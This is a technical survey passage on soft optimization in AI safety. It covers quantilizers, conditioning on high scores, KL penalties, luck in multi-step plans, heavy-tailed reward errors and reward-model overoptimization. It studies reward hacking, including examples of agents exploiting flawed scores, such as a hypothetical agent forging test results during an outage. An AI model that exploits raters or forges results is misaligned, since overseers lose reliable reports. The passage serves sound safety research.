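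AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner prefers conditioning to reinforcement learning from human feedback for current language models. In the version Steiner has in mind, the model is prompted with a high human rating, as described earlier. Such a model is meant to reproduce the variety of highly rated text, whereas reinforcement learning pushes a model to remove any variation that could lower the reward. Steiner also sees a benefit like that of quantilization. The model has less incentive to exploit its raters' biases if the requested rating is high but one that people regularly achieve.

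Steiner concedes that conditioning is a harder learning problem and usually performs worse, and that a conditioned model still exploits raters when the requested rating is extreme. Steiner is also unsure how useful conditioning will be for agents that act in the real world, because producing a variety of typical policies matters less for them.

A method produces the same outputs whether we call it inference or optimization. The Bayesian view is more useful as a guide to design, because it prompts people to ask what event the score is evidence for, as Wang and colleagues did.

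### Selection pressure, capability and harm

A system can be highly capable with little selection. Suppose an old model solves a problem in one attempt in a million, and a newer model solves it in half its attempts. Getting a solution takes 19.9 bits of selection from the old model but only one bit from the new one, and the solutions may be equally good. If developers then train the new model to succeed every time, it needs no selection. Similarly, a quantilizer over superhuman plans would be superhuman even at q = 1, where it samples from the base distribution without any selection.

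Ranking the options can also take a great deal of intelligence. A quantilizer that chooses between two plans uses at most one bit, but it might need an excellent model of the world economy to tell which plan is better. The theory of bounded rationality mostly leaves out the work of ranking. Ortega and colleagues assume in their opening illustration that evaluating any policy takes a constant number of steps, and *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) leaves the relation between KL costs and a computation's time and memory to future work.

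Limited selection doesn't guarantee limited harm either, because the quantilizer's cost bound is a multiple of the base cost. One bit of selection permits a cost of 2,000,000 if the base cost is 1,000,000, while nearly 20 bits permit only 10,000 if the base cost is 0.01.

With a KL budget, even the base cost doesn't determine how much harm is possible, because the same expected cost can come from frequent small accidents or one very rare disaster. The budget may limit benefits more reliably than harms. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves, under its assumptions, that capping KL divergence also caps expected true value. But even a budget of 2.30 nats doesn't cap the harm from a sufficiently rare and costly exploit.

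## Chance outcomes and many-step plans

The quantilizer's cost bound is simple to prove when every output has one fixed score. But an agent that places bets, calls unreliable software or faces an opponent can do the same thing twice and get different results, so selecting the good results also selects for good luck.

### One action with a random result

Let s(x) be the chance that action x succeeds. The base distribution's success rate is q = Σ p(x)s(x), and conditioning on success gives

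π(x) = p(x)s(x)/q.

Since s(x) is at most 1, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. The cost bound therefore still holds even if the harm also depends on chance, as long as C(x) is the action's average hidden cost.

Conditioning loses the quantilizer's optimality because it weights each action by its chance of success instead of ranking actions by expected score. Russo gives the example of two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, which the base policy picks equally often, so q is 0.5. A 0.5-quantilizer always picks the better option, while conditioning picks it only 50.5% of the time. Conditioning therefore raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the available gain. Russo points out that such a failure is at least easy to see, because the policy hardly changes.

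Conditioning on a high score can do worse than this. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action always earns 10 points and another earns 100 points once in a hundred tries and nothing otherwise. An agent that conditions on 100 points always takes the second action, which earns 1 point on average. If the base policy takes both actions equally often, conditioning only doubles the probability of the second action, so hidden harm can at most double. The cost bound limits only harm that the score doesn't measure, and here the loss is in the score itself. Russo's theorem that conditioning never lowers the success rate still holds, but "success" here means reaching 100 points.

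Selecting a top percentage of the results has the same flaw. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) shows this for the cross-entropy method, a widely used search method that repeatedly samples candidate solutions, scores them, and shifts its sampling towards the best few per cent. When the scores are noisy, it optimizes a quantile of each solution's results instead of their mean.

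Suppose a safe solution always scores 10 and a risky one scores 100 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. If the search keeps the top 10% of results, the risky solution's share of the population halves each round, because only 5% of its attempts are kept, compared with 10% overall. If the search keeps the top 1%, the risky solution's share grows up to fivefold per round, and it takes over despite its lower mean score of 5. In effect, the search compares the two solutions' 90th percentiles in the first case and their 99th percentiles in the second. Goschin and colleagues offer a variant, Proportional CE, that optimizes the mean.

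A designer can also run each action several times and rank the averages, which brings the method closer to a true quantilizer. But stronger selection needs more runs. With five runs per action, the 1% long shot from Yang and colleagues averages 20 points or more about 5% of the time, so if half of the candidates are long shots, a filter that keeps the top 1% still keeps only long shots. With 50 runs per action, a long shot beats the safe action only about once in 100,000 comparisons.

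### A coin toss before the choice

The cost bound itself can fail when chance intervenes before the agent acts. Suppose an episode begins with a fair coin toss. After heads, success is assured. After tails, the agent can succeed only through an exploit, which the base policy uses with probability 0.001. The base success rate is

q = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.5005,

so the cap on the density ratio should be about 2. And in the successful base runs the exploit is indeed only about twice as common as in all base runs. It appears in one successful run out of 1,001, because nearly all the others began with heads.

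However, an agent cannot choose heads. If it conditions on success again after seeing tails, the exploit is the only action that can still succeed, so the agent always takes it. The exploit's probability over the whole episode rises from 0.0005 to 0.5, a factor of 1,000. If the exploit has a hidden cost of 2,000, the agent's expected cost is 1,000, compared with 1 for the base policy and a supposed limit of 2.

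The failure has a simple formula. At each step, an action that changes the chance of success from V to Q becomes Q/V times as likely. Without luck, the chance of success after one action is also the chance before the next, so the factors cancel along a successful run and leave 1/q. With luck, they leave

(1/q) × the product of (chance of success before each random event)/(chance after it).

Bad luck therefore raises the cap. Tails lowers the chance of success from 0.5005 to 0.001, a factor of 500, so the cap rises by the same factor, from 2 to 1,000.

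The problem is visible in Russo's measure of policy change only when each state is examined separately. After tails, the χ² divergence is 999, which equals the relative gain in success, as Russo's identity requires. But the theorem's overall measure is only about 1, because it weights each state by how often successful base runs pass through it, and few of those runs involve tails. The new policy will meet tails in half of its episodes. Russo warns against confusing successful base runs with runs of the new policy, since successful runs select for "lucky draws" from the environment, which a policy can't recreate by imitating the actions. Russo's conclusion that exact success conditioning cannot cause dangerous distribution shift is fair for the success rate, which rises here from 50% to 100%, but it doesn't extend to hidden harm.

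One way to keep the bound is to choose a complete plan before the toss and stick to it. A plan says what to do after heads and what to do after tails, so it counts as a single action with a random result, and the earlier proof applies. Conditioning on success then selects a plan containing the exploit with probability 0.002, up from 0.001, and the success rate rises only from 50.05% to 50.1%. An agent can succeed after tails only by using the exploit, which is not a mild change however it is measured.

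This matters for training language-model agents, because *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes imitating only the successful runs as standard practice there too. Imitating those runs step by step would reproduce their distribution for plain text, but not for an agent that uses tools, because it meets real chance events. Suppose a database is down in half of the runs, and an agent can then pass its tests only by forging the result. The few forged runs will be the training set's only examples of what to do during an outage. With a thousand successful runs, there might be only one such example, so a real model could well learn something else. It would learn the forgery more reliably from a larger training set.

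### Tilting the environment's luck

Exponential tilting has its own problem with chance. Levine attributes it to applying the weight exp(R/β) to whole runs, which include the environment's responses as well as the agent's actions. The weighting therefore makes good luck more likely along with good actions, and an agent that copies its actions from the tilted runs acts as though it could partly control luck.

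Suppose an action leads to a random total score R. Tilting whole runs multiplies the action's base probability by the average of exp(R/β), the same factor it would get if it were certain to earn β ln E[exp(R/β)] points. The table compares this value with the expected score for three actions at β = 1.

| Action | Expected score | Value implied by tilting whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points for certain | 5 | 5 |
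| 20 points with probability 1%, otherwise 0 | 0.2 | 15.4 |
| 6 points with probability 99%, otherwise a loss of 1,000 | −4.1 | 6.0 |

If the base policy takes all three actions equally often, the long shot appears in the tilted runs about 33,000 times as often as the safe action. The last row is more worrying for safety, because a 1% chance of losing 1,000 points lowers the action's value by only 0.01. Tilting gives almost no weight to runs in which the disaster happens, so the agent accepts the risk even though the score correctly reflects the disaster.

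Levine's remedy holds the environment's probabilities fixed and lets only the policy change. Under the best policy, an action's value is then its expected future score minus the expected penalty for later departures from the base policy. KL-regularized reinforcement learning does this when the penalty applies to the agent's choices, because the agent trains on outcomes that occur with the environment's real probabilities. In the table's example, the agent would favor the safe action over the long shot by a factor of about 120. Exact tilting of whole runs therefore agrees with KL-regularized reinforcement learning for a single text with a known score, but the two can differ sharply when actions have chance outcomes.

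The difference also affects attempts to sample a tilted run one action at a time. An appendix to *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* credits Ben Edelman with a method that multiplies each action's base probability by the expected exponential of the total reward that follows. This is exact if the environment is deterministic. Otherwise, the expectation also averages over the environment's chance outcomes, and the agent becomes as optimistic as in the table's last column.

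Holding luck fixed doesn't solve the problem in the coin example, because the coin has already landed when the agent chooses. With a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the KL-regularized optimum at β = 1 uses the exploit after tails with probability 0.27%. At β = 0.1 the probability is 96%, about 960 times the base policy's. The 1/q limit for pass/fail scores still applies at each decision, but q must be the pass rate at that moment, which is 0.001 after tails.

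### Agents that ask for a high score

Researchers have tested selection by luck most thoroughly in decision transformers, which imitate past runs that reached a requested total score. Most standard benchmarks hid the problem because their environments were deterministic or nearly so. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a small gambling game to expose it. The agent can take a certain reward of 1 or choose between two gambles, and the training data contain all three actions equally often. One gamble gives a reward of 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Among the runs that earned exactly 1, a third used this gamble, so an agent conditioned on a reward of 1 also takes it a third of the time and averages −0.17.

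More data can't correct this, since the agent has learned the conditional distribution accurately. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, increasing the data twentyfold, to 5 million frames, left the return-conditioned agent's performance unchanged. Paster and colleagues prove that such an agent can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that a run reached the goal gives no extra information about the environment's chance outcomes. The *expected* score of the behaviour meets this condition, but a total score usually doesn't.

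ESPER is meant to estimate that expected score from recorded runs. It sorts the runs into clusters and trains the sorting so that a run's cluster doesn't help to predict how the environment will respond. It then labels each run with the average score of its cluster and trains an agent on those labels. In the gambling game, all runs with the same action would ideally be in the same cluster, whatever the outcome.

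The best return-conditioned agent averaged −0.02 in the gambling game, while ESPER earned the maximum of 1. In 2048, where the reward is 1 for making a 128 tile, the best return-conditioned agent averaged 0.57 and ESPER averaged 0.81. Conservative Q-learning, a method that estimates the expected future reward of each action, scored 1 in the gambling game and 0.70 in 2048. Paster and colleagues also tested Connect Four against an opponent that leaves the rightmost column open 20% of the time, and ESPER won almost every game. They report the return-conditioned agent's best average as 0.8 in one place and no more than 0.2 in another, so the size of ESPER's lead is unclear. ESPER needs a good learned model of the environment, and its results can vary with the clusters it finds.

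How much luck can a return-conditioned agent tolerate? Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, bound the gap between the score an agent asks for and the score it gets on average. Suppose a run has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the environment departs from its usual response with probability at most ε at each step, and the base policy reaches the requested total with probability at least α. If the agent also updates its target as rewards arrive, the shortfall is at most

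ε(1/α + 2)H².

For an exact target, the density ratio is capped at 1/α, so a more selective request needs a more predictable environment. With ten steps, ε = 0.0001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.12 points. If only one base run in 10,000 reaches the target (α = 0.0001), the bound rises to about 100 points, which is useless because no run can earn more than 10.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show the problem with one-step examples. If one action always gives a reward of 0.99 and another gives 1 once in a hundred tries and 0 otherwise, an agent conditioned on a reward of 1 always takes the second action and averages 0.01. Conditioning on 0.99 would fix that case. In their harder example, no target works. Suppose a good option succeeds 90% of the time but the base policy picks it only 10% of the time, while a bad option succeeds 10% of the time and is picked 90% of the time. Successful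 runs then contain both options equally often, so an agent conditioned on success succeeds only half the time.

Luck explains little of the large gap between that and the 90% available. Most of it comes from staying near the base policy. A quantilizer with q = 0.18, the base success rate, would succeed only 54% of the time, because it can't make the good option more than about 5.6 times as likely as it is under the base policy. Someone who trusts the score completely will call the gap a failure, while someone worried about harms the score misses may gladly accept it.

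Yang and colleagues remove luck more directly. Their method learns a summary of each run's future, with the constraint that the summary must carry no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and current action reveal. At the start of a run, the agent samples many possible summaries, estimates the expected score for each, and conditions on the best. Yang and colleagues prove that, with accurate learning, the agent's real average score matches the estimate. They also criticize ESPER because its labels can merge very different behaviours that have the same average score, and because it doesn't allow for randomness in the rewards.

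In tests on the good-and-bad-option problem, return conditioning did not favor either option at any setting, while the new method found the better one. Further tests used FrozenLake, a grid game in which the agent sometimes slips sideways, and varied how often the agents that produced the training data moved at random. At 30%, the methods performed similarly. At 70%, the decision transformer did hardly better than plain imitation, while the new method still performed reasonably well. On simulated robots with added noise, the new method generally beat the decision transformer, with larger gains on the harder tasks.

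These remedies also make the density ratio accurate again. Yang and colleagues' proof includes the step that, under their assumptions, an agent conditioned on a luck-free summary z produces exactly the distribution of recorded runs that have that summary. By Bayes' rule, no run can then be more than 1/P(z) times as likely as in the data. In the coin example, the luck-free summary "uses the exploit if tails comes up" has probability 0.001, so the cap is 1,000, which is the true figure. The exploit is just as dangerous as before, but a designer can now judge the danger from how rare z is and refuse summaries that are too rare. The method as Yang and colleagues describe it applies no such limit and takes the best summary it finds.

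Luck can distort a request for safety in the same way. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the conditional formula to several returns at once, so a designer can set a target for each. If one target were "no accidents", a reckless action that avoids an accident 90% of the time would keep 90% of the weight of a perfectly safe one, so the formula alone does little to separate careful runs from lucky ones.

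When GRPO trains a language-model agent, it scores each attempt relative to its group, so a tool failure or grading error can make a good attempt look bad. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) calculates that if a grader wrongly fails 10% of correct answers, 57% of groups with eight correct answers will show score differences caused only by grading errors. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, such errors average out over many groups, so they slow learning without teaching the agent to gamble. Filtering for success discards the unlucky attempts, so their bad luck doesn't average out.

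Sakib tried giving every attempt in a group the same pattern of tool faults. In a simulated back office, this raised a small model's final success rate by 5.1 percentage points on average, with gains in all three repetitions. But it missed the study's preregistered target for learning speed, and it made almost no difference to learning under grading errors. Sakib also proves that sharing the noise can sometimes make the training signal noisier.

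When agents write notes for themselves, chance outcomes can affect their later choices without any training. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave language models logs of a task with two interchangeable tools, one more reliable than the other. Models that read a lesson a model had written after the better tool failed by chance chose the worse tool in 11.6% of later runs, compared with 0.4% after a lesson from a success. The effect was much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no such effect, so these models overreacted to bad luck but showed little sign of the preference for gambles that return conditioning produces.

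### Quantilizing each step or the whole plan

Choosing a complete plan keeps the cost bound but can take an enormous number of samples. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task with no randomness in which fewer than one in 10^(H/2) runs of H steps would teach an agent the right first move. For 20-step runs, that is fewer than one in ten billion. Methods that evaluate single moves can avoid this by combining good moves from different runs. A quantilizer could similarly select from the top fraction of moves at every step, but Jessica Taylor showed in 2015 that this is not the same as quantilizing the whole plan.

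In Taylor's example, an agent plays two games, names a number between 0 and 1 in each, and earns that many points. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 1/8. If the agent quantilizes each game separately, both numbers fall between 0.875 and 1. Such pairs make up 1/64 of the base distribution, so each becomes 64 times as likely. If the agent quantilizes the pair as a single plan, it draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. These make up 1/8 of the base distribution, so each becomes 8 times as likely.

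The separate quantilizers average a total of 1.875 points, against 1.667 for the plan quantilizer. But if all the harm lies in pairs where both numbers exceed 0.875, they do 64 times the base harm. Using a larger fraction in each game, about 0.35, would reduce their multiplier to 8 but lower their average total to 1.646. By the optimality theorem, the plan quantilizer has the highest mean score possible under its cap.

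When each of n independent choices is quantilized, the expected harm can be up to (1/q)ⁿ times its base value. Even at a mild q = 0.5, that factor is about a million after 20 choices. If each choice instead adds its own harm regardless of the others, the original bound applies to each choice, and the total expected harm is at most 1/q times the base total, however many choices there are.

Taylor warns that this assumption can be very dangerous, and gives the example of a stock-trading agent. Every minute the agent buys or sells one share, and the base distribution does each with probability one half. A computer elsewhere writes down a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. An agent could sell only on the minutes that correspond to the 1s in the source code of a hostile AI. No single trade would be harmful alone or more than twice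 as likely as under the base distribution, but the exact sequence would be 2^1,000,000 times as likely.

Taylor points out that quantilizing each trade independently for profit wouldn't produce that sequence, because the score doesn't favour it. The example shows only that a limit on each step can't rule the sequence out. Real steps can also be linked in more ordinary ways, such as a series of small permissions that together give an agent control of a server. Taylor left open whether an assumption weaker than "harms simply add up across steps" would permit independent quantilization while still forbidding an agent to spell out the program.

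## Errors in the score and the weight of its tail

Selecting outputs by a faulty score can favor the wrong ones, even when the base distribution is trusted. The score is R = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is the error in its score. X is positive when the score overrates an output and negative when it underrates one. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* shows that even if the errors average out to zero for every output, the top-scoring output will tend to be worth less than its score, because a positive error probably helped to put it on top. How much less depends on how common very large errors are.

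### Light and heavy tails

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that exp(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed. A normally distributed error is light-tailed. With mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws. An error with P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1 is heavy-tailed. Its standard deviation is similar, at 0.87, but it exceeds 10 about once in a thousand draws and 100 about once in a million.

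*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, proves that a KL penalty is nearly useless when the score is heavy-tailed. For any target mean score and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. If true value is light-tailed, such a policy's gain in true value approaches zero as the budget shrinks.

The proof uses a policy that raises the probability of scoring above a very high threshold t and keeps the relative probabilities of the other outputs the same. Suppose V follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and X is independent of V with the 1/x³ tail. The score then also exceeds a large t with probability about 1/t³. Raising this probability to 10/t increases the mean score by about 15 points at any large t, because outputs above t score 1.5t on average.

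| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | Density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in mean score | Most that true value could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 million | 0.15 | 15 | 0.55 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 trillion | 0.0003 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 10¹⁹ | 0.0000004 | 15 | 0.0009 |

The last column gives the bell-curve limit √(2K) for a KL budget K. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the density ratio. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks as t grows while the gain in score stays the same. If the probability is raised to 1/t^0.8 instead, as in the paper's own illustration, the mean score grows without limit while the KL divergence still goes to zero.

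For such a score, the average of exp(R/β) is infinite at every temperature, so no tilted distribution exists and the KL-regularized objective has no maximum. The theorem shows that bad policies exist but doesn't establish which policy training will find. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and KL divergence would both grow, possibly along with true value. Bounding the score prevents the problem but can introduce other errors. For instance, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing larger.

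### Raising the threshold

Threshold conditioning fails in the same limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that as the threshold t rises, the mean true value of outputs scoring above t approaches the mean under the base distribution. They assume that error and true value are independent, that the error's tail is heavy in a slightly stronger sense, and that the tail of true value is thinner by more than a factor of t.

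An output can score 30 because its true value is exceptional or because the error in its score is extreme. In the example, an error of 30 occurs once in 27,000 draws, while a true value near 30 almost never occurs. Nearly all the outputs that pass therefore have extreme errors, and because the errors are independent of true value, the true values of those outputs are ordinary. The table compares this heavy-tailed error with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1.

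| Fraction of outputs kept | Mean true value, heavy-tailed error | Mean true value, bell-curve error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 in 27,000 | 0.1 | 3.0 |

The two errors give almost the same result at mild selection, so a designer who tested only the top 10% could not tell that stricter selection would eliminate the gain.

When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, both methods keep increasing true value. For tilting, this is because exp(R/β) equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If V and X are independent and both factors have finite averages, the tilt changes true value as if there were no error. In the bell-curve case, it raises mean true value by 1/β. For thresholds, the theorem requires that the error tail thin out faster than any exponential and that true value have no upper limit. Very high scores then come increasingly from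 high true value.

Whether the error is independent of true value matters as much as how heavy its tail is. The paper gives an example in which true value follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value, yet the highest scores come from mediocre outputs with large errors. The paper says that true value approaches 0 as selection for high scores strengthens. The limit should be 1, because the mediocre outputs with true value nearest 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score. With either limit, true value stops growing.

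### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the written texts both looked roughly bell-shaped. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

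They also searched directly for sequences that Starling overrated. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 points. Heavy-tailed errors are dangerous because they let a policy gain much more score for the same distance from the chat model.

The evidence is reassuring only about common outputs. A sample of 16,000 will usually miss an exploit that turns up once in a million draws, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. The measurements were also of the score rather than its error, and a light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but does not prove it. Strictly, a model that scores a finite set of texts cannot have a heavy tail, so the practical question is whether its largest errors are large enough to matter despite their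 rarity.

### What a fixed fraction preserves

Both failures occur in the limit where the threshold goes to infinity and the fraction q of outputs that pass goes to zero. A quantilizer with a fixed q does not approach this limit and corresponds to one row of the last table. At q = 0.1, it gains 1.3 points of true value, and its mean error is at most ten times the base mean of 1.5. Any other harm is also at most ten times its base level. The policy in the first table that is 0.0003 nats from the base distribution has no such protection, since it makes some outputs 10 trillion times as likely.

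But a fixed q does not guarantee a benefit. If every error in the example were a thousand times larger, the errors would almost entirely determine the ranking, and the quantilizer's outputs would have ordinary true value.

Wahi gives an exact example with five outputs, in which the base distribution's mean true reward is 0.31. One score overrates two rare, poor outputs. As selection strengthens, tilting raises true reward to about 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40, while best-of-n peaks at 0.68 and falls towards 0.10. A 0.2-quantilizer would get 0.79, because the best output is four times as common as the two overrated ones together. Another score overrates the most common output, which is worthless. Tilting and best-of-n then lower true reward from the start, and a 0.2-quantilizer would return the worthless output every time.

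### Chi-squared penalties

A limit on the average density ratio falls between a KL budget and a quantilizer's cap. (The χ² divergence is this average minus 1.) If the average ratio is at most M, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π|X| ≤ √(M × E_p[X²]).

With M = 10 and a mean squared error of 1, the mean size of the error after selection is at most 3.2. Each kind of limit therefore needs a different assumption about the tail.

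| Limit on selection | What must be finite under the base distribution | Mean error after selection is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Every density ratio at most 1/q | The mean size of the error | (1/q) × that mean |
| Average density ratio at most M | The mean squared error | √(M × mean squared error) |
| KL divergence at most K | The mean of exp(sX) for some s > 0 | (K + ln E_p[exp(sX)])/s |

The error with a 1/x³ tail has a finite mean square, so a χ² limit controls it, but a KL budget doesn't. An error with a 1/x^1.5 tail has a finite mean but an infinite mean square, so only the quantilizer's cap controls it. A KL budget does help if the error can vary by at most a fixed width w. Wahi shows that under a budget of K nats, the mean error then rises by at most w√(K/2). At 2.30 nats, however, this bound is uninformative because it exceeds w, and the mean error can't rise by more than w anyway.

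Huang and colleagues use the same inequality to analyse language models with imperfect reward models. For best-of-n, their bound on the loss in true reward includes a term √(n × mean squared error), which grows with the number of draws, and they prove that the loss does grow this way on some problems. Their χ²-regularized method sets the strength of selection separately from the number of draws, so extra draws don't weaken its guarantee.

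A designer can also set the penalty according to how well the score tracks true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on a method by Laidlaw and colleagues, which assumes that the score and true reward have correlation r under the base policy. The method multiplies the square root of the χ² divergence between the optimized and base policies by the score's standard deviation and √(1 − r²), then subtracts the result from the expected score. The penalty is zero when the score is perfectly correlated with true reward. The divergence compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, so it also reflects steering into situations the base policy rarely reaches.

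Liu and colleagues instead choose the policy that does best against the worst true reward with the given correlation. If selection raises the mean score by g, then true reward rises by at least

r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²),

with both rewards measured in standard deviations. For a 0.1-quantilizer with bell-curve scores, g is 1.75 and χ² is 9. At a correlation of 0.9, the guaranteed gain is 0.52. At 0.8 it is slightly negative, while a 0.5-quantilizer still guarantees a gain of 0.28. A correlation of 0.8 would count as excellent for many proxies, and it already rules out a guaranteed benefit from taking the top tenth. In five test environments, the new method had better worst-case returns than that of Laidlaw and colleagues, which is unsurprising since it optimizes for them.

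### Quantilizing human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading scores:

- In Mountain Car, the aim was to reach the finish quickly, but the score rewarded being far to the right. There were 901 demonstrations.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot was supposed to travel forward without falling, but the score rewarded leaning forward. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
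- In Video Pinball, the score was the game's own, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. There were 380 demonstrations.

Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate only the best-scoring demonstrations, with the fraction ranging from the top half to the top 1%. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learner that was trained on the misleading score and not penalized for departing from the demonstrations.

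Reinforcement learning got high scores and low true reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat it each time. In Hopper, the quantilizer network trained on the top 1% did substantially better than plain imitation, while those trained on larger fractions barely improved on it. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Video Pinball is the only one of the three where harm is the only thing the score leaves out, so the quantilizer's guarantee doesn't cover the other two. Carey expected the best results there but didn't get them. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four. The experiment supports quantilizing over unrestricted maximization, but it gives little reason to prefer quantilizing to copying people.

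### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a GPT-3 model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

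The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL and fitted constants a and b, the gold score followed

d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose the curve's form using data with up to 1,000 draws, and that form correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the decline after the peak was gentler. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance.

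Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold score, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. They also found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve it at any given KL divergence, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

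Independent bell-curve noise can't explain the fall, because it would make the gold score rise by a fixed share, Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)), of any rise in the proxy score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the proxies' failure on text unlike their training data. For example, a proxy might learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that error and true value are dependent, since the reward models they measured had light tails. They concede that the models in the earlier study may have had heavier tails.

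*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgments.

### Recent work on selecting among samples

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies how true reward changes as selection gets stronger. The paper states that true reward can change direction at most once, so it either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. If so, the best number of draws is easy to find.

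Their theorem claims this for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose that, in order of increasing score, about 90% of outputs are worthless, 10% are good, one in 10,000 is worthless and one in 100 million is good. Best-of-n then returns a good output 10% of the time with one draw, 99% with 100 draws, 1% with a million and nearly always with ten billion. The result does hold for best-of-n and tilting if true reward changes direction at most once as the score increases.

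The paper also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of draws to 1 plus a Poisson random variable with mean μ. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of a tilted distribution with the same mean score. It also keeps every density ratio at or below μ + 1, the average number of draws, so it limits density ratios as a quantilizer does. The accompanying HedgeTune algorithm uses examples with known true rewards to choose the strength of selection.

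In tests on school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of best-of-n first rose and then fell as the number of draws increased. The accuracy of their χ² method did not decline in this way.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, tune how much weight to give both the score and the generator. Their method raises the base probabilities to one power and the exponentiated score to another, and fits both powers to 200 examples with known answers. They tested it on multiple-choice science questions, where the generator alone was right 63.4% of the time, using an artificial score whose accuracy they could vary. When the score was poor, the fitted method relied on the generator. When the score did worse than guessing, the method gave it a negative weight, which favored the answers it rated low.

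They also combined four small language models on mathematics problems. When the weakest model generated the answers, plain sampling was right 43.7% of the time, the best version of best-of-n 59.4%, and the fitted combination 62.8% when it always returned its top choice. With the strongest generator, best-of-n was slightly ahead of the fitted combination, at 84.5% to 84.3%.

### Setting q from the known error

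In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen proposes choosing how strongly to select based on how accurate the score is known to be. A designer usually doesn't know how much hidden harm the base distribution does, but can test the score on outputs whose true values are known. This test gives an upper bound on the score's average error under the base distribution, and selection can multiply that error by at most 1/q.

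In the simplest version, the designer knows that the score is wrong by at most k on average. The true value after quantilizing is then at least

mean score − k/q,

and the designer chooses the q that makes this as large as possible. *Another view of quantilizers* had already shown that with this information the best rule is always a quantilizer. For bell-curve scores with a standard deviation of 1, k = 0.05 gives a best q of about one tenth and a guaranteed true value of 1.25. Reducing k to 0.005 allows a q of about one in 70 and guarantees 2.2. A more accurate score therefore earns stronger selection.

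Gillen prefers a richer version, in which the agent has a probability distribution over each plan's true value and a bound on how badly that distribution fits the truth. The best rule is then often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also excludes the highest-scoring plans because their estimates are too uncertain. The agent would become more cautious in unfamiliar situations without anyone having to list the dangers. Gillen demonstrates this only in toy examples with an invented error bound, and concedes that people will be tempted to remove a limit that makes the agent less capable.

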